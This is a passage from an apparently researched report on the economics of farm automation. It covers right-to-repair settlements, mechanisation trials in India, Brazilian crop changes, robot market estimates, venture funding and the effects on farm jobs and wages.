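Access to software also affects who earns the repair income. A mechanic may be able to replace a faulty sensor but not to clear the error code or pair the new part with the tractor's computer. For years John Deere reserved its full repair tools for authorised dealers, which raised costs and waiting times, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). The shortage of technicians was therefore partly due to restricted access to these tools.

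The Federal Trade Commission and five states settled their lawsuit against Deere in July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources its dealers get, on "fair and reasonable" terms. These include tools to reset fault codes and pair electronic parts, according to AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers*.

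Farmers had also sued Deere, and the company agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million. After legal fees, that comes to roughly $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Willie Cade, a campaigner for repair rights, calculates that a typical 500-acre farm pays more than that for one dealer visit. Access to the tools is probably worth more to farmers than the payment, since it could save money on every later breakdown and let independent shops compete for the work.

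The July settlement covers only Deere, so a grower with another company's weeding robot may still depend on the manufacturer. Deere also doesn't have to share a new repair tool until more than half its dealers have it, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). A small-town mechanic could therefore fix an older combine, but the owner of a new driverless tractor might still have to wait for the dealer.

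## Farm machines where labour is plentiful

When Americans left farming in large numbers after 1940, factories were hiring. Many farmworkers in poorer countries have no such alternative. About 44 per cent of India's workforce is in agriculture, and around 80 per cent of its farm holdings are two hectares or smaller, according to J-PAL's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials.)

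Low wages also mean that a machine saves little money for each hour of work it replaces. In the south Indian state of Karnataka, men preparing land for planting earned about 355 rupees a day, according to Caunedo and Kala's *Mechanizing Agriculture* (2021). That was roughly $5 at the time, or about 60 cents an hour. At that wage, the hypothetical $300,000 machine in the opening section, which saves 20 hours a hectare, would save $12 a hectare. It would have to work more than 5,800 hectares a year to break even. The average Indian holding in 2015 was 1.08 hectares, according to IGC's *The impact of formal mechanisation access on agricultural productivity*, so the machine would have to serve about 5,400 farms.

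### Hiring instead of buying

Small farms can still use ordinary machines by hiring them. In Karnataka fewer than 2 per cent of the farmers studied owned a cultivator or a rotavator, which breaks up soil with spinning blades, but over 90 per cent hired some equipment. In Ejura-Sekyedumase, a maize-growing district of Ghana, 79.7 per cent of smallholders used tractor services, according to *Tractor Service Utilization, Profitability, and Adoption Determinants Among Smallholder Maize Farmers* (2024). The larger farms there ranked a lack of available machines as their second-biggest obstacle. As with spray drones, neighbouring farms tend to need the machines in the same weeks.

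Small machines can also spread where workers or draft animals are scarce. CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre, found that both shortages encouraged farmers in Nepal to adopt mini-tillers.

A very cheap robot could pay for itself even where wages are low. Lowenberg-DeBoer imagines a small wheeled machine that learns to sow, weed and harvest, and costs as much as a motorbike, $500 to $1,000. If a $1,000 robot lasted five years, needed $50 of upkeep a year and saved 50 days of work per hectare each year at $5 a day, it would break even on a single hectare. He calls producing such a machine an enormous engineering and business challenge. The small robots available to American vegetable growers cost perhaps $20,000.

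### A trial of rental vouchers

In 2019 Caunedo and Kala worked with one of India's largest machinery-hire companies to test what happens when hiring machines becomes cheaper. They enrolled about 7,100 farmers in 190 Karnataka villages, most of them growing rice, cotton or maize. They offered vouchers to 13 farmers in each of 70 villages, to 34 farmers in each of another 70, and to nobody in the rest. Twenty farmers in every village served as a comparison group.

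Farmers with less than four acres (1.6 hectares) received 2,100 rupees and the others 3,500. This paid for two or three hours of machine hire, about a third of what the average farm used in a season. Nearly half the recipients got half the value in cash instead, which made no significant difference to how much machinery they used.

In the comparison group, 11 per cent of farmers hired machines from the company's centres. The vouchers raised that share by about 30 percentage points. Farmers used the extra machines almost entirely to prepare the land, but most of the labour saving came later in the season, in jobs that people still did by hand. Caunedo and Kala attribute this to deeper, repeated tilling, which leaves fewer weeds and straighter rows. The table shows their estimates for farmers who received the full voucher, converted to days per hectare.

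| Workers | Days per hectare in the comparison group | Change with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the family | 36 | −16% |
| Women in the family | 22 | −17% |
| Hired men | 69 | −5% (not significant) |
| Hired women | 94 | −12% |

In another version of *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala (2022) report no significant effect on revenue, yields or profit per acre, although spending on fertiliser, seed and similar inputs fell by 13 per cent.

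The evidence on off-farm income is weaker. Caunedo and Kala give the increase as 3.6 per cent in their introduction and about 40 per cent in their results. The larger figure comes from comparing each household's income before and after the trial. The difference in income levels after the trial was not significant, nor was any increase in the share of households with off-farm income. More than two thirds of households had none, which makes percentage changes hard to estimate.

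Caunedo and Kala infer that machines free families from supervising hired workers. Men in the family did this in 88 per cent of households, and only 3 per cent used hired men. Hired workers may slack off when nobody is watching, so a family that needs fewer of them can spend less time in the field. The number of hired workers per supervising family member rose by about 6 per cent. In their model, the vouchers were worth as much to farming households as a 7.6 per cent rise in consumption, and about two thirds of that gain was extra leisure. This calculation doesn't include the hired women's lost work.

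The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Vouchers worth two or three hours, used by about a third more farmers, should have added roughly an hour of machine use per farm, but Caunedo and Kala estimate 4.5 hours. If the whole labour saving came from the farmers whom the voucher persuaded to hire, each of them cut about 60 days of work per hectare, more than a quarter of the season's total, which is a lot for a few hours of tractor use.

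### What happens when the whole village can use the machine

The trial provides little evidence about wages because it mainly compares neighbours in the same village, who hire from the same group of workers. If the vouchers had lowered the village wage, farmers with and without vouchers would both have paid less, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

The vouchers also reached too few farms to affect wages much. A separate census by Caunedo and Kala found about 270 farmers per village. If 34 of them hire women for 12 per cent fewer days, demand for women's labour in the village falls by about 1.5 per cent, and the women may find work on other farms. If every farmer made the same cut, demand would fall by 12 per cent and the women would have no unaffected farms to turn to. Caunedo and Kala found no effect on wages but warn that a subsidy for everyone could affect them.

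A trial in the neighbouring state of Telangana avoided this problem by randomising whole villages. Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, studied drum seeders, simple plastic devices that a farmer rolls across a damp field to drop rice seed in rows. They eliminate the entire task of transplanting seedlings by hand, although they aren't robots. In 205 villages, the local government rented out the seeders for 250 rupees a day and state advisers trained farmers to use them.

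Only 4 per cent of farmers used drum seeders, up from 1 per cent, but they were mostly larger farmers, and the area they sowed this way grew from 14 acres to 50 (6 hectares to 20) per village. Women's days of hired work fell by 7 per cent, and farmers paid 6 per cent less per acre transplanted. Together, these imply that women's transplanting earnings fell by about 13 per cent. Farmers who kept transplanting by hand also gained, because they paid the lower rate. Brownstone estimates that the poorest fifth of households lost income and that the largest landowners gained most.

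If wages in Karnataka responded in the same way, a 12 per cent fall in demand for hired women would lower their pay by about 10 per cent. This is a rough guess, because transplanting has to be done within a short period, so wages for it may be unusually sensitive to demand.

Before the trial, village leaders in Telangana told Brownstone that a labour shortage was farmers' biggest problem, and they didn't expect drum seeders to hurt transplanters. The shortage had pushed transplanting wages up by nearly 45 per cent in ten years, after allowing for inflation, but drum seeders still hurt the workers.

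Lower wages also slow further mechanisation, because they make hand transplanting cheaper for farmers who still use it. In Brownstone's model, a government jobs programme that absorbed half the lost work would limit the fall in wages to 5.5 per cent, instead of 6.3 per cent, and increase the use of drum seeders by 30 per cent.

### Why women lose more of the work

Machines have often taken over tasks that women do. Mechanisation reduced women's labour on Indian farms significantly more than men's between 1999 and 2011, especially in weeding, according to research summarised by ADBI, the Asian Development Bank's research institute. In the Karnataka trial, 73 per cent of households said hired women weeded by hand, while 35 per cent said hired men did.

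Women also find it harder to look for work elsewhere. Only 2.5 per cent of the women in Brownstone's survey worked outside their village during the main season. Those who transplanted wanted about two more days of work per fortnight from India's rural jobs programme than women in the comparison villages, but Brownstone found no sign that the programme provided them. Wives were also less likely to have their husbands' permission to work outside the village (40 per cent against 50). Brownstone suggests that higher farm earnings allowed husbands to be stricter. The difference almost disappeared among women who transplanted every season.

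Few people would want to preserve the job for its own sake, because transplanters crouch in mud for hours, exposed to snakes, mosquitoes and waterborne disease. Earlier research found that wives were willing to pay more for a drum seeder than their husbands. Brownstone also cites evidence from Italy, where rice growers gave up hand transplanting after the 1950s and rice-growing areas later had more women in paid work. A woman whose family owns rice land may therefore gain from the machine as a farmer but lose from it as a hired worker.

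### Soy and maize in Brazil

Over a longer period, displaced workers may find other jobs. *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) studies two changes in Brazilian farming between 2000 and 2010: herbicide-tolerant soy, which lets farmers spray weeds instead of ploughing before they sow, and a second maize crop in the same year.

Comparing places that planted more soy with places that planted less could be misleading. A new factory might raise local wages and lead farmers to switch to soy because it needs few workers, in which case industry would have changed farming. Bustos and colleagues therefore used an FAO database that estimates how much each area could grow, given its soil and weather, with traditional and with modern methods. The gap between the two estimates predicts how much an area stood to gain from the new technology,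 and a new factory can't change it. They tested whether areas with more to gain developed differently after Brazil legalised the soy in 2003.

Where soy had more potential, output per farmworker rose, farms used less labour per hectare, and industrial employment grew faster. Each 1 per cent rise in farm labour productivity lowered agriculture's share of employment by 0.16 percentage points and raised manufacturing's share by about the same amount. In the average municipality, where 38 per cent of workers were in farming, a 10 per cent rise in productivity would lower that share to 36.4 per cent. In areas better suited to the second maize crop, farms used more labour per hectare, there were fewer industrial jobs, and wages grew faster.

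The reason is that land is limited:

farm jobs = hectares of land × crops per year ÷ hectares of crop per worker per year.

A hypothetical municipality with 10,000 hectares, one crop a year and one worker for every 50 hectares has 200 farm jobs. If the new soy lets each worker handle 80 hectares, 125 jobs remain. If farmers instead grow a second crop on half the land, they need 300 workers. Soy and maize both sell at world prices, so farms don't have to cut prices to sell a larger harvest. But saving labour on soy doesn't add land where the displaced workers could be employed.

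Most farm robots, like the soy, mainly reduce the work per hectare. Electric irrigation pumps in India seem closer to the maize. *Does Reliable Electricity Mean Lesser Agricultural Labor Wages?* (2023) finds that the pumps greatly increase demand for farm labour, possibly because irrigated land can grow more crops.

As Brazilian workers moved into industry, industrial wages fell in regions where soy had more potential, and about a third of the adjustment came from people moving away. Local service jobs didn't increase significantly, perhaps because few landowners lived nearby to spend their extra income. A follow-up by Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues, *Industrialization without Innovation*, finds that most of the workers who left farming were unskilled and went to the least skill-intensive industries. It also finds that manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in these regions.

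The two studies are compatible. Labour-saving farming can lead to industrial jobs within a decade, as it did in Brazil, but the women in Telangana had one season to adjust and almost no work outside their village.

### What FAO advises

Like the economist Diane Charlton, FAO thinks automation's effect on workers depends on why farms automate. A background study for FAO concludes that automation is unlikely to cause unemployment when rising wages and scarce labour drive it. But if governments promote it with subsidies where workers are plentiful, it could raise unemployment and hold down wages. FAO therefore advises governments not to subsidise or restrict automation, and to help workers retrain and small producers get access to machines. It also recommends social protection for the least skilled workers, according to Down To Earth's *Inaccessibility of agri-automation to small-scale producers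 can deepen inequalities*.

The warning about subsidies is sound, because a subsidy can make a machine profitable for the farmer even when it costs more than the labour it saves. But the evidence from Telangana suggests that rising wages alone don't protect workers. Wages there had been rising fast, and the rental fee could cover the cost of a drum seeder in about two seasons, though the government provided the devices and the training. Whether displaced workers can get other jobs seems to matter at least as much as why farmers bought the machine.

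### Migrant jobs and exports

Robots in rich countries could also affect workers in poorer ones. Lowenberg-DeBoer expects automation to remove jobs mainly in fruit and vegetables, where many rich countries depend on migrants. He argues that the loss would therefore be primarily "a problem for the sending country". He calls the outcome mixed, because these jobs often pay badly and keep workers away from their families but also let them send money home.

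Someone who works 45 hours a week for 26 weeks at California's H-2A minimum of $16.90 an hour earns about $19,800. If robots eliminated a tenth of the roughly 400,000 H-2A positions certified in fiscal 2025, workers would lose nearly $800 million a year in pay at that rate. Their home countries would lose less, because the workers spend part of their pay in the United States and could earn something at home.

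This is still conjecture. Lowenberg-DeBoer does not estimate how many jobs or how much money the countries that send migrant workers would lose, and in 2022 he knew of no public economic analysis of autonomous crop machines in developing countries. H-2A hiring is still growing, so any jobs lost to robots have been too few to reverse that growth.

The effect on exports is even less certain. Suppose a kilogram of berries costs $5.00 to grow in a rich country, including $2.00 for labour. A poorer country with the same other costs but only $0.40 for labour could grow it for $3.40 and deliver it for $4.60 after $1.20 of freight. If a robot halved the rich country's labour cost and added $0.50 in machine costs, berries grown there would cost $4.50 and undercut the imports. The same robot would save the exporter at most $0.40 a kilogram on labour, less than the $0.50 it adds in machine costs.

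By one account, the tomato harvester kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. Fruit-picking robots might have the same effect, but they are not yet cheap or fast enough to do so on a large scale. Coffee and bananas are much safer than berries from competition with automated farms in rich countries, because most of those countries don't have the climate to grow them.

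## Is agriculture the first large market for robots?

Farms bought robots early, but farms are not the largest market outside factories. Households buy far more robots than farms do, and so do warehouses, unless farm drones count as robots. "First" could mean the earliest market, the one that buys the most robots or the one that spends the most on them, and each meaning requires different evidence.

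### Early, but small for decades

Farms were among the early buyers of service robots, which are, roughly, robots that do something other than make goods in a factory. Lely introduced its milking robot in 1992. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), places the main wave of new service-robot manufacturers about two decades later, in the 2010s.

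Dairy farms were not large buyers, though. Worldwide, they acquired a little over 35,000 milking boxes in the 25 years to 2017. At $175,000 each, these would have cost about $6 billion. Factories now spend $16.7 billion a year on robots, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026).

### How many robots farms buy

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of robots for professional use outside factories at almost 250,000 in 2025. The table adds DJI's reported drone sales and IFR's latest published figure for farm robots, which is from 2024.

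| Type of robot | New machines in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for housework | 34.2 million |
| Industrial robots | over 600,000 |
| DJI farm drones, to mid-November | over 200,000 |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 |
| Farm robots, without drones (2024) | about 19,500 |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 |
| Full-size humanoid robots | about 7,000 |

The home was the first mass market for robots outside factories, measured by the number of robots. Among professional robots in 2024, farm robots ranked fourth, behind logistics, hospitality and cleaning robots, and made up about a tenth of sales. IFR reports that sales of farm robots fell 6 per cent that year, mainly because fewer cultivation and milking robots were sold.

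IFR's announcement for 2025 gives no figure for farm robots, but an upper limit can be calculated from its other figures. Apart from logistics robots, all other categories together had sales of at most 132,500, and hospitality and cleaning robots ranked second and third overall. Farm robots can't have outsold either category, so they accounted for at most a third of those sales, or about 44,000, which is well under half the logistics total.

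These figures cover only the suppliers in IFR's sample, so IFR treats its totals as a minimum. For 2024, it had data from 294 of the 944 producers it knew of, and 51 of those 294 had sold nothing yet. Farm sales that year would have to be more than five times the reported number to match the logistics figure, which is also a minimum.

The sample also changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one report with the next. In its 2025 report, IFR counted 102,900 logistics robots sold in 2024. In its 2026 report, it counted 117,500 for 2025 and reported a 21 per cent increase, which implies only about 97,000 in 2024. Comparing the two reports directly would give growth of 14 per cent.

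### Whether drones and guided tractors count

The farm total looks small partly because IFR generally leaves out drones. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) includes them only in special cases, especially when they are fully autonomous. DJI's sales alone are about ten times IFR's farm figure, so most spray drones must be missing from it.

Adding 200,000 drones to IFR's total would make agriculture the largest market for professional robots, with roughly half of about 450,000 machines. But a fair comparison would also include the drones that other industries use for filming, surveying and inspection, and the American communications regulator considers spray drones a minority of the drone market. Agriculture might still lead among drones that fly themselves, because spray drones follow a planned route while pilots steer many of the others, but no published count settles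 the question.

Tractors with automatic steering are harder to classify because they still need a driver. IFR follows an international standard under which a vehicle that follows a predetermined path with outside guidance is a "robotic device", not a robot. Milking robots and driverless tractors that plan their own paths count as robots, but a tractor that only uses satellite positioning to steer along a set line probably doesn't.

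Other surveys use broader definitions. In *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (Daily, 2026), the investor Michael Rose describes navigation technology in tractors and combines as "fully deployed, fully commercialized". Driverless tractors number only in the hundreds in the countries that have figures, so he must mostly mean guidance with a driver in the cab. By that definition, farms have used robots on a large scale for about two decades.

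IFR also excludes military robots and self-driving passenger vehicles, so even if agriculture ranked first in its statistics, another industry outside factories could be larger.

### How much farms spend on robots

Spending is harder to compare because IFR counts machines and publishes few prices. If the $16.7 billion covers the 542,000 industrial robots that IFR (2026) reports for 2024, they cost about $31,000 each on average. North American buyers paid more. The figures in RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) work out to about $56,000 for each of the 10,325 robots they ordered in the last quarter of 2025.

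If all 19,500 farm robots cost as much as a milking box, they would come to $3.4 billion. That is probably too high, because many feeding and barn-cleaning robots are simpler. The 200,000 drones would add $3.6 billion at the T50's list price of $18,000. The total of $7 billion is less than half of what factories spend on robots.

Agriculture probably isn't the largest market for robots outside factories either. At a hypothetical $300 each, consumer robots would bring in more than $10 billion. Logistics robots would match agriculture's $7 billion at an average price of about $60,000, and would match the drones alone at $31,000. IDTechEx's *Service Robots 2026-2036* names logistics and cleaning as the largest service-robot markets. The firm was very optimistic about farm robots in 2020, so it has no obvious bias against agriculture.

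### Why market estimates disagree

Market research firms publish much more precise figures for farm robots, but the figures differ widely. Fortune Business Insights, in a listing on the research reseller GII, puts the market at $8.13 billion in 2025 and $9.20 billion in 2026. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, gives $25.85 billion without explaining what the figure includes.

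Differences in what analysts count could easily produce a gap that large. Fortune Business Insights includes drones, robotic tractors and livestock robots. If a farmer fits $40,000 of autonomy hardware to an $850,000 tractor, one analyst might count $40,000 and another $890,000. The gap can widen further if only some analysts include software subscriptions, repairs and contractors' fees.

Forecasts widen these differences. Fortune's two figures imply growth of 13 per cent a year, while Machine Herald reports 22 per cent. Over ten years, a market of $8.13 billion would grow to about $28 billion at the lower rate and $58 billion at the higher one.

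The $8.13 billion figure is compatible with the rough total of $7 billion above, which leaves out every drone maker except DJI. The $25.85 billion figure would need a much broader definition, perhaps one that includes guided tractors.

### A ceiling from the American wage bill

Another approach is to ask how much farms could afford to spend. A robot that only saves labour can't be worth more than the wages it replaces, which gives

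yearly ceiling = wage bill × share of work automated × share left after running costs × share that farms will pay.

In the United States, 1.53 million people worked in agriculture for a wage in 2023. If each worked 2,000 hours at the 2024 farm wage of $18.12, together they earned about $55 billion. The worker count comes from a survey that misses H-2A workers. Adding 398,000 of them, each working 45 hours a week for 26 weeks at the same wage, brings the total to about $64 billion.

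Next, suppose that robots could do half of this work, which is Stavros Vougioukas's upper estimate for fruit harvesting. Supervision and energy use up a fifth of the saving, and farms want to keep a quarter of the rest as a reward for taking the risk. The ceiling is then

$64 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = $19 billion a year.

This covers buying and maintaining the machines. If robots could do only a tenth of the work, the maximum would be just under $4 billion.

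The last three percentages are guesses, and the result is proportional to each. The ceiling would be higher if the calculation included unpaid family labour, which is most of the labour that milking robots save, and benefits such as using less herbicide. Still, the $19 billion estimate helps explain why Payne called agriculture potentially the largest robot market by revenue, because automating half of the hired farm work in one rich country could support a market about as large as the world's current market for factory robots.

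The potential market may be far larger, because 916 million people worldwide work in farming, forestry and fishing. But most of the work is in countries where wages are too low for today's robots to save employers money.

### The Japanese estimate

*Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection* (Tanaka and Sato, 2026) estimates that robots could be worth up to 4.3 trillion yen a year to Japanese agriculture, or about $29 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. The paper uses the estimate to support its proposal for a farm data marketplace, and describes every figure in the estimate as a maximum.

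Replacing labour accounts for 2.2 trillion yen, about half of the total. Tanaka and Sato add farm income, hired labour and work clothing, which come to an average of 2.54 million yen per farm, and multiply by 867,045 farms. A robot can save the cost of hired labour, but farm income is what the family has left after paying its bills. Part of that income is a return on land and equipment. The rest becomes a saving only if the family uses the freed time for other paid work or values it as leisure.

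Even if the whole 2.2 trillion yen were pay for work, applying the assumptions used for the United States would reduce it to about 660 billion yen ($4.4 billion), or roughly $5,100 a year per farm. With that sum, an average farm could hire a machine or share one with its neighbours, but it could not buy a milking robot.

The largest of the other items, 1.15 trillion yen, assumes that robots prevent pest losses equal to 20 per cent of the value of the country's crops. The total also includes all losses from bad weather, although robots can't prevent typhoons. Higher yields are a separate item, so the total probably counts some of the pest benefit twice.

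Tanaka and Sato suggest that the potential world market could be hundreds of times as large as Japan's. But by their own figures, Japan produces 2.7 per cent of world farm output, so the world market should be about 37 times as large. Their example, in which robot companies earn 1 per cent of the value, or 43 billion yen a year, is a much more cautious guide to sales.

### What the successful machines have in common

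The table compares the five machines described earlier. The labour savings are for different kinds of work, so the percentages can't be ranked.

| Machine | Task | Season | Cost of an error | Utilisation | Labour saved | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robot | Tending animals | All year | A late milking or a missed illness | Day and night | Up to 18% of farm work | 69% of Norway's milk |
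| Driverless tractor | Driving over a field | A few weeks at a time | Small in tillage, larger in sowing | Up to 20 hours a day in season | 75% of driving if one person oversees four | Hundreds of kits |
| Spray drone | Blanket spraying | Several treatments a season | Uneven dose or drift | Low on a small farm, high for a contractor | About 95% compared with a knapsack, none compared with a tractor | Hundreds of thousands |
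| Laser weeder | Treating single plants | About 27 weeks at Braga Fresh | A dead crop plant | 951 hectares a year at Braga Fresh | 69% of hand weeding there | Probably hundreds |
| Picking robot | Selective harvesting | 6 to 10 weeks per crop | Bruised or lost fruit | 600 to 1,200 hours a year | Perhaps 25% if it picks half | Trials and pilots |

How much a robot gets used seems to explain the pattern best. Milking robots work every day, and contractors keep spray drones busy by travelling between farms. Picking robots have the shortest season and make the most expensive mistakes. Driverless tractors can work long days in season, but they have little labour to save. Price matters too, because a drone costs a small fraction of what a laser weeder does.

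The usual reasons for expecting agriculture to be an early market for robots are less reliable predictors of where robots are adopted first. Picking is the most repetitive of these jobs and the one where growers most need workers, yet it is the furthest from automation. Tractors are the machines farmers know best, but farmers adopted unfamiliar drones much faster than driverless tractors. Familiarity and labour shortages may make farmers want robots, but adoption also depends on whether the robots work well enough.

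The premise about slow machines on private land is stronger. It helps explain why driverless tractors can work in fields but not on public roads. It applies to all farm robots, though, so it can't explain why one spread before another.

Warehouses have this advantage too, along with level floors, shelter and year-round work. The robots in IFR's largest logistics class work indoors, where they encounter only trained people. A warehouse robot that works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, runs for 4,800 hours annually, at least four times as long as a picking robot. Much of the argument for farms as an early market therefore applies better to warehouses.

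Five machines are too few to separate the effect of utilisation from those of price, difficulty and regulation. Spray drones, for example, would probably look less successful if China had restricted them as the European Union does.

### Investment in 2025 and 2026

Venture capital matters most for machines that don't yet pay for themselves. Venture investment in farm technology of all kinds peaked at $13.2 billion in 2021, according to the *Q2 2026 Agtech Report* from the data company PitchBook (Frederick and Wilkins, 2026). Investment fell to $6.6 billion in 2024 and recovered to $7.4 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $2.4 billion, about a third less than in the first half of 2025.

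Farm automation and equipment companies raised $858 million in the 12 months to June 2026, but only $57 million of that came in the last three months, compared with an average of $267 million in the previous three quarters. That quarter may have been unusually weak, and the driverless-tractor company Sabanto raised a large round soon afterwards. But the share of farm-technology investment going to automation and indoor farming combined has also fallen, from about 23 per cent in 2024 to 17 per cent in early 2026.

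Investment totals for broader categories can hide how little money goes to robots. "Precision agriculture" companies raised $533.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to AgTechNavigator's *State of VC in agtech* (2026). They raised $338.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, but $210 million of that went to Tomorrow.io, a weather-forecasting company.

A few companies also receive most of the money. Precision Farming Dealer's *Where the 2025 Funding Went* reports more than $180 million in funding for weeding and field robots in 2025. Ecorobotix, a Swiss maker of precision sprayers, raised $105 million of this and Carbon Robotics raised $20 million. Early-stage companies were struggling to raise capital, according to AgTechNavigator, and many used their own money or public funding.

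Investors may be leaving because the market is maturing and established manufacturers are taking over. Caterpillar bought the autonomous-tractor company Monarch in 2026, and the Israeli defence company Elbit bought Bluewhite, which works in the same field. But PitchBook gives no price for either deal, so it is unclear whether the companies were successful or had run out of money.

The crop-robot market doesn't look settled. The consultancy The Mixing Bowl found 400 crop-robot companies in 2026, 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to Daily. Of these, 36 per cent were new to its survey, while 20 per cent of the earlier companies had left. If all $858 million had gone to these 400 companies, each would have received about $2 million on average, which wouldn't pay for many years of developing a picking robot.

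Farm technology's share of all venture capital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in the year to June 2026, mostly because investors put more money into other industries. The amount farm technology raised fell by only 11 per cent.

An investor interviewed in AgFunderNews' *From experimentation to impact* is more hopeful, arguing that open-source software and simulation let start-ups develop robots with less capital. That is plausible for software, but someone still has to pay for a fleet. Frederick and Wilkins describe a shift towards charging growers by the hectare or by the amount harvested, which spares the grower a large purchase but means the supplier must pay for the machines. A fleet of 100 at $300,000 each would cost $30 million, more than half of what the automation segment raised in the second quarter of 2026.

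The fall in venture capital will probably slow picking robots the most. Large manufacturers back drones and driverless tractors, and milking robots are already an established industry.

### Would general-purpose robots change the order?

A robot that could pick strawberries in spring, prune vines in winter and pack fruit in between would not be limited by short seasons, as picking robots are. Suppose such a machine costs $50,000, lasts five years, needs $10,000 of upkeep a year and works at a fifth of a person's speed. The table shows the cost of using it to replace one hour of human work.

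| Hours worked in a year | Machine only | With a remote operator at $16.90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $167 | $251 |
| 4,000 | $25 | $110 |

At 4,000 hours a year, the machine would cost about as much as the $25-an-hour picker in the earlier examples. But it could not compete if a person had to steer it all the time. Even an operator abroad who earned $5 an hour would double that cost, because replacing one hour of picking takes five hours of steering.

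Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt at a general-purpose machine. About 7,000 full-size models were sold in 2025, the first year for which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted them. The IFR says most current applications are specialised and often need remote operation, and there is no strong business case yet. In idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), Werner Kraus, a robotics researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer IPA, calls for a realistic view of their potential and maturity. Farms may not need the human shape, since wheels or tracks are simpler than legs for carrying a load along a row.

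General-purpose software could matter sooner than humanoid bodies. One strawberry robot has already learned to pick fruit by training on recordings of people steering its arm. A model trained on many crops might need far fewer examples to learn a new one. Such a model would help less where the main problem is mechanical, as it was with the New Zealand kiwifruit robot.

Such a model would need a lot of data, but Tanaka and Sato report that most farm datasets cover only particular crops, farms, seasons or tasks. Their proposed marketplace would pay farmers for recordings and charge buyers more for those that show rare events. If the minimum price were 1,000 yen, a recording with one event that makes up 1 per cent of all footage would start at 5,600 yen. Tanaka and Sato have not yet built or simulated the marketplace.

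Short seasons also slow data collection, whereas a warehouse robot can collect data all year. General-purpose robots will therefore probably become useful in factories and warehouses before open fields. Their first farm jobs will probably be in packing sheds and greenhouses, because these have level floors and longer seasons.

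## What automation is likely to do to farm jobs and wages

People who study or sell farm robots disagree about how the machines will affect workers, partly because they have different farms in mind. A robot that fills vacant jobs in one county could replace workers in another.

Growers and robot companies usually say that robots do work nobody else will. Walt Duflock of Western Growers told Agri-Pulse that labour is growers' "biggest scarcity", and that they can lose the crop if they miss the crew by a single day. The study of 16 orchard operations supports this view, since automation displaced nobody there. But growers can also automate instead of hiring, which reduces the number of jobs without displacing anyone. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Autonomous tech is coming to farming* describes a grower, with five acres and two workers, who installed automatic irrigation partly because it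 cost less than hiring.

Others expect robots to displace workers who have few alternatives. Sparrow and Howard think the losses will outweigh the new jobs. According to Choices Magazine (2025), digital farming depends on the experience of an ageing workforce that it may also displace.

A third view is that automation can raise pay by making the remaining workers more productive. Its main advocates are the agricultural economists Alexandra Hill, Diane Charlton and Edward Taylor.

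### The case for more jobs and better pay

Hill, Charlton and Taylor (2025), in *Workforce Implications From Farm Automation*, argue that automation can raise both employment and wages by increasing farm output and creating better-paid, more desirable jobs in related industries. They say the result depends on why farms automate and how the effects spread through the food system, so governments have a large role in making the result a good one.

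*Automation and social impacts* (Charlton, Hill and Taylor, 2022), the background study for FAO mentioned earlier, is by the same economists and reviews much of the relevant evidence. Its clearest example of rising employment comes from Zambia, where farmers had spare land but too few people to work it. Farmers who hired tractors through a private sharing business more than doubled their incomes on average, mainly by cultivating more land. They also seem to have hired more people for the tasks that tractors couldn't do.

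Automation can also create jobs in processing the harvest. In Morocco, mostly men grow the crocuses that saffron comes from, and women do nearly all the processing. A machine that made the flowers cheaper to grow could reduce men's work and increase women's.

In the United States, stricter immigration enforcement between 2005 and 2012 reduced the number of dairies and the amount of milk produced in affected counties. The remaining dairies produced more milk per hour of work and were more likely to use automated equipment. Charlton and colleagues presume, reasonably, that more dairies would have closed without the technology.

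The Zambian result depends on spare land and a market for the extra food. Californian strawberry growers would find it much harder to expand their market. The new jobs must also suit the people who lost the old ones, and the economists warn that harvest workers may lack the necessary skills. They accept that automation "naturally implies a smaller agricultural workforce", so their case for higher employment depends heavily on jobs beyond the farm. They also say it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace those jobs to particular machines when the whole food system is changing.

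An employer won't knowingly pay workers more than their work is worth. Choices Magazine's *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* cites a 2018 study that found that shortages of harvest workers persisted in California because their work wasn't valuable enough to support higher pay. A machine that makes each worker more productive raises the maximum wage an employer will pay.

Raising the limit doesn't necessarily raise the wage, though. Suppose a picker fills five trays an hour at $3.50 a tray and earns $17.50. If a robot carries the trays and the picker can fill six, hourly pay rises to $21 at the same rate. But the grower could cut the rate to $2.92 a tray and keep hourly pay at about $17.50. Competition for workers makes such a cut harder, but cheap machines limit how far competition can raise wages, as they seem to have done after the Bracero programme ended.

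### What 33 studies found

Apicella's *Automation in Agriculture* reviews 33 peer-reviewed studies. Overall, they suggest that automation reduces demand for repetitive, low-skilled work and increases demand for technical skills. Some also find that the number of middle-level jobs falls while the numbers of skilled jobs and insecure, low-paid jobs rise.

The results for total employment are mixed. British agriculture lost about 19.6 per cent of its workforce in a decade, though automation may not have been the cause. Mechanisation did not necessarily reduce total employment in American nurseries and greenhouses, and these businesses could pay more to keep skilled workers. An Irish study found that displaced workers have a harder time in rural areas with few other kinds of job.

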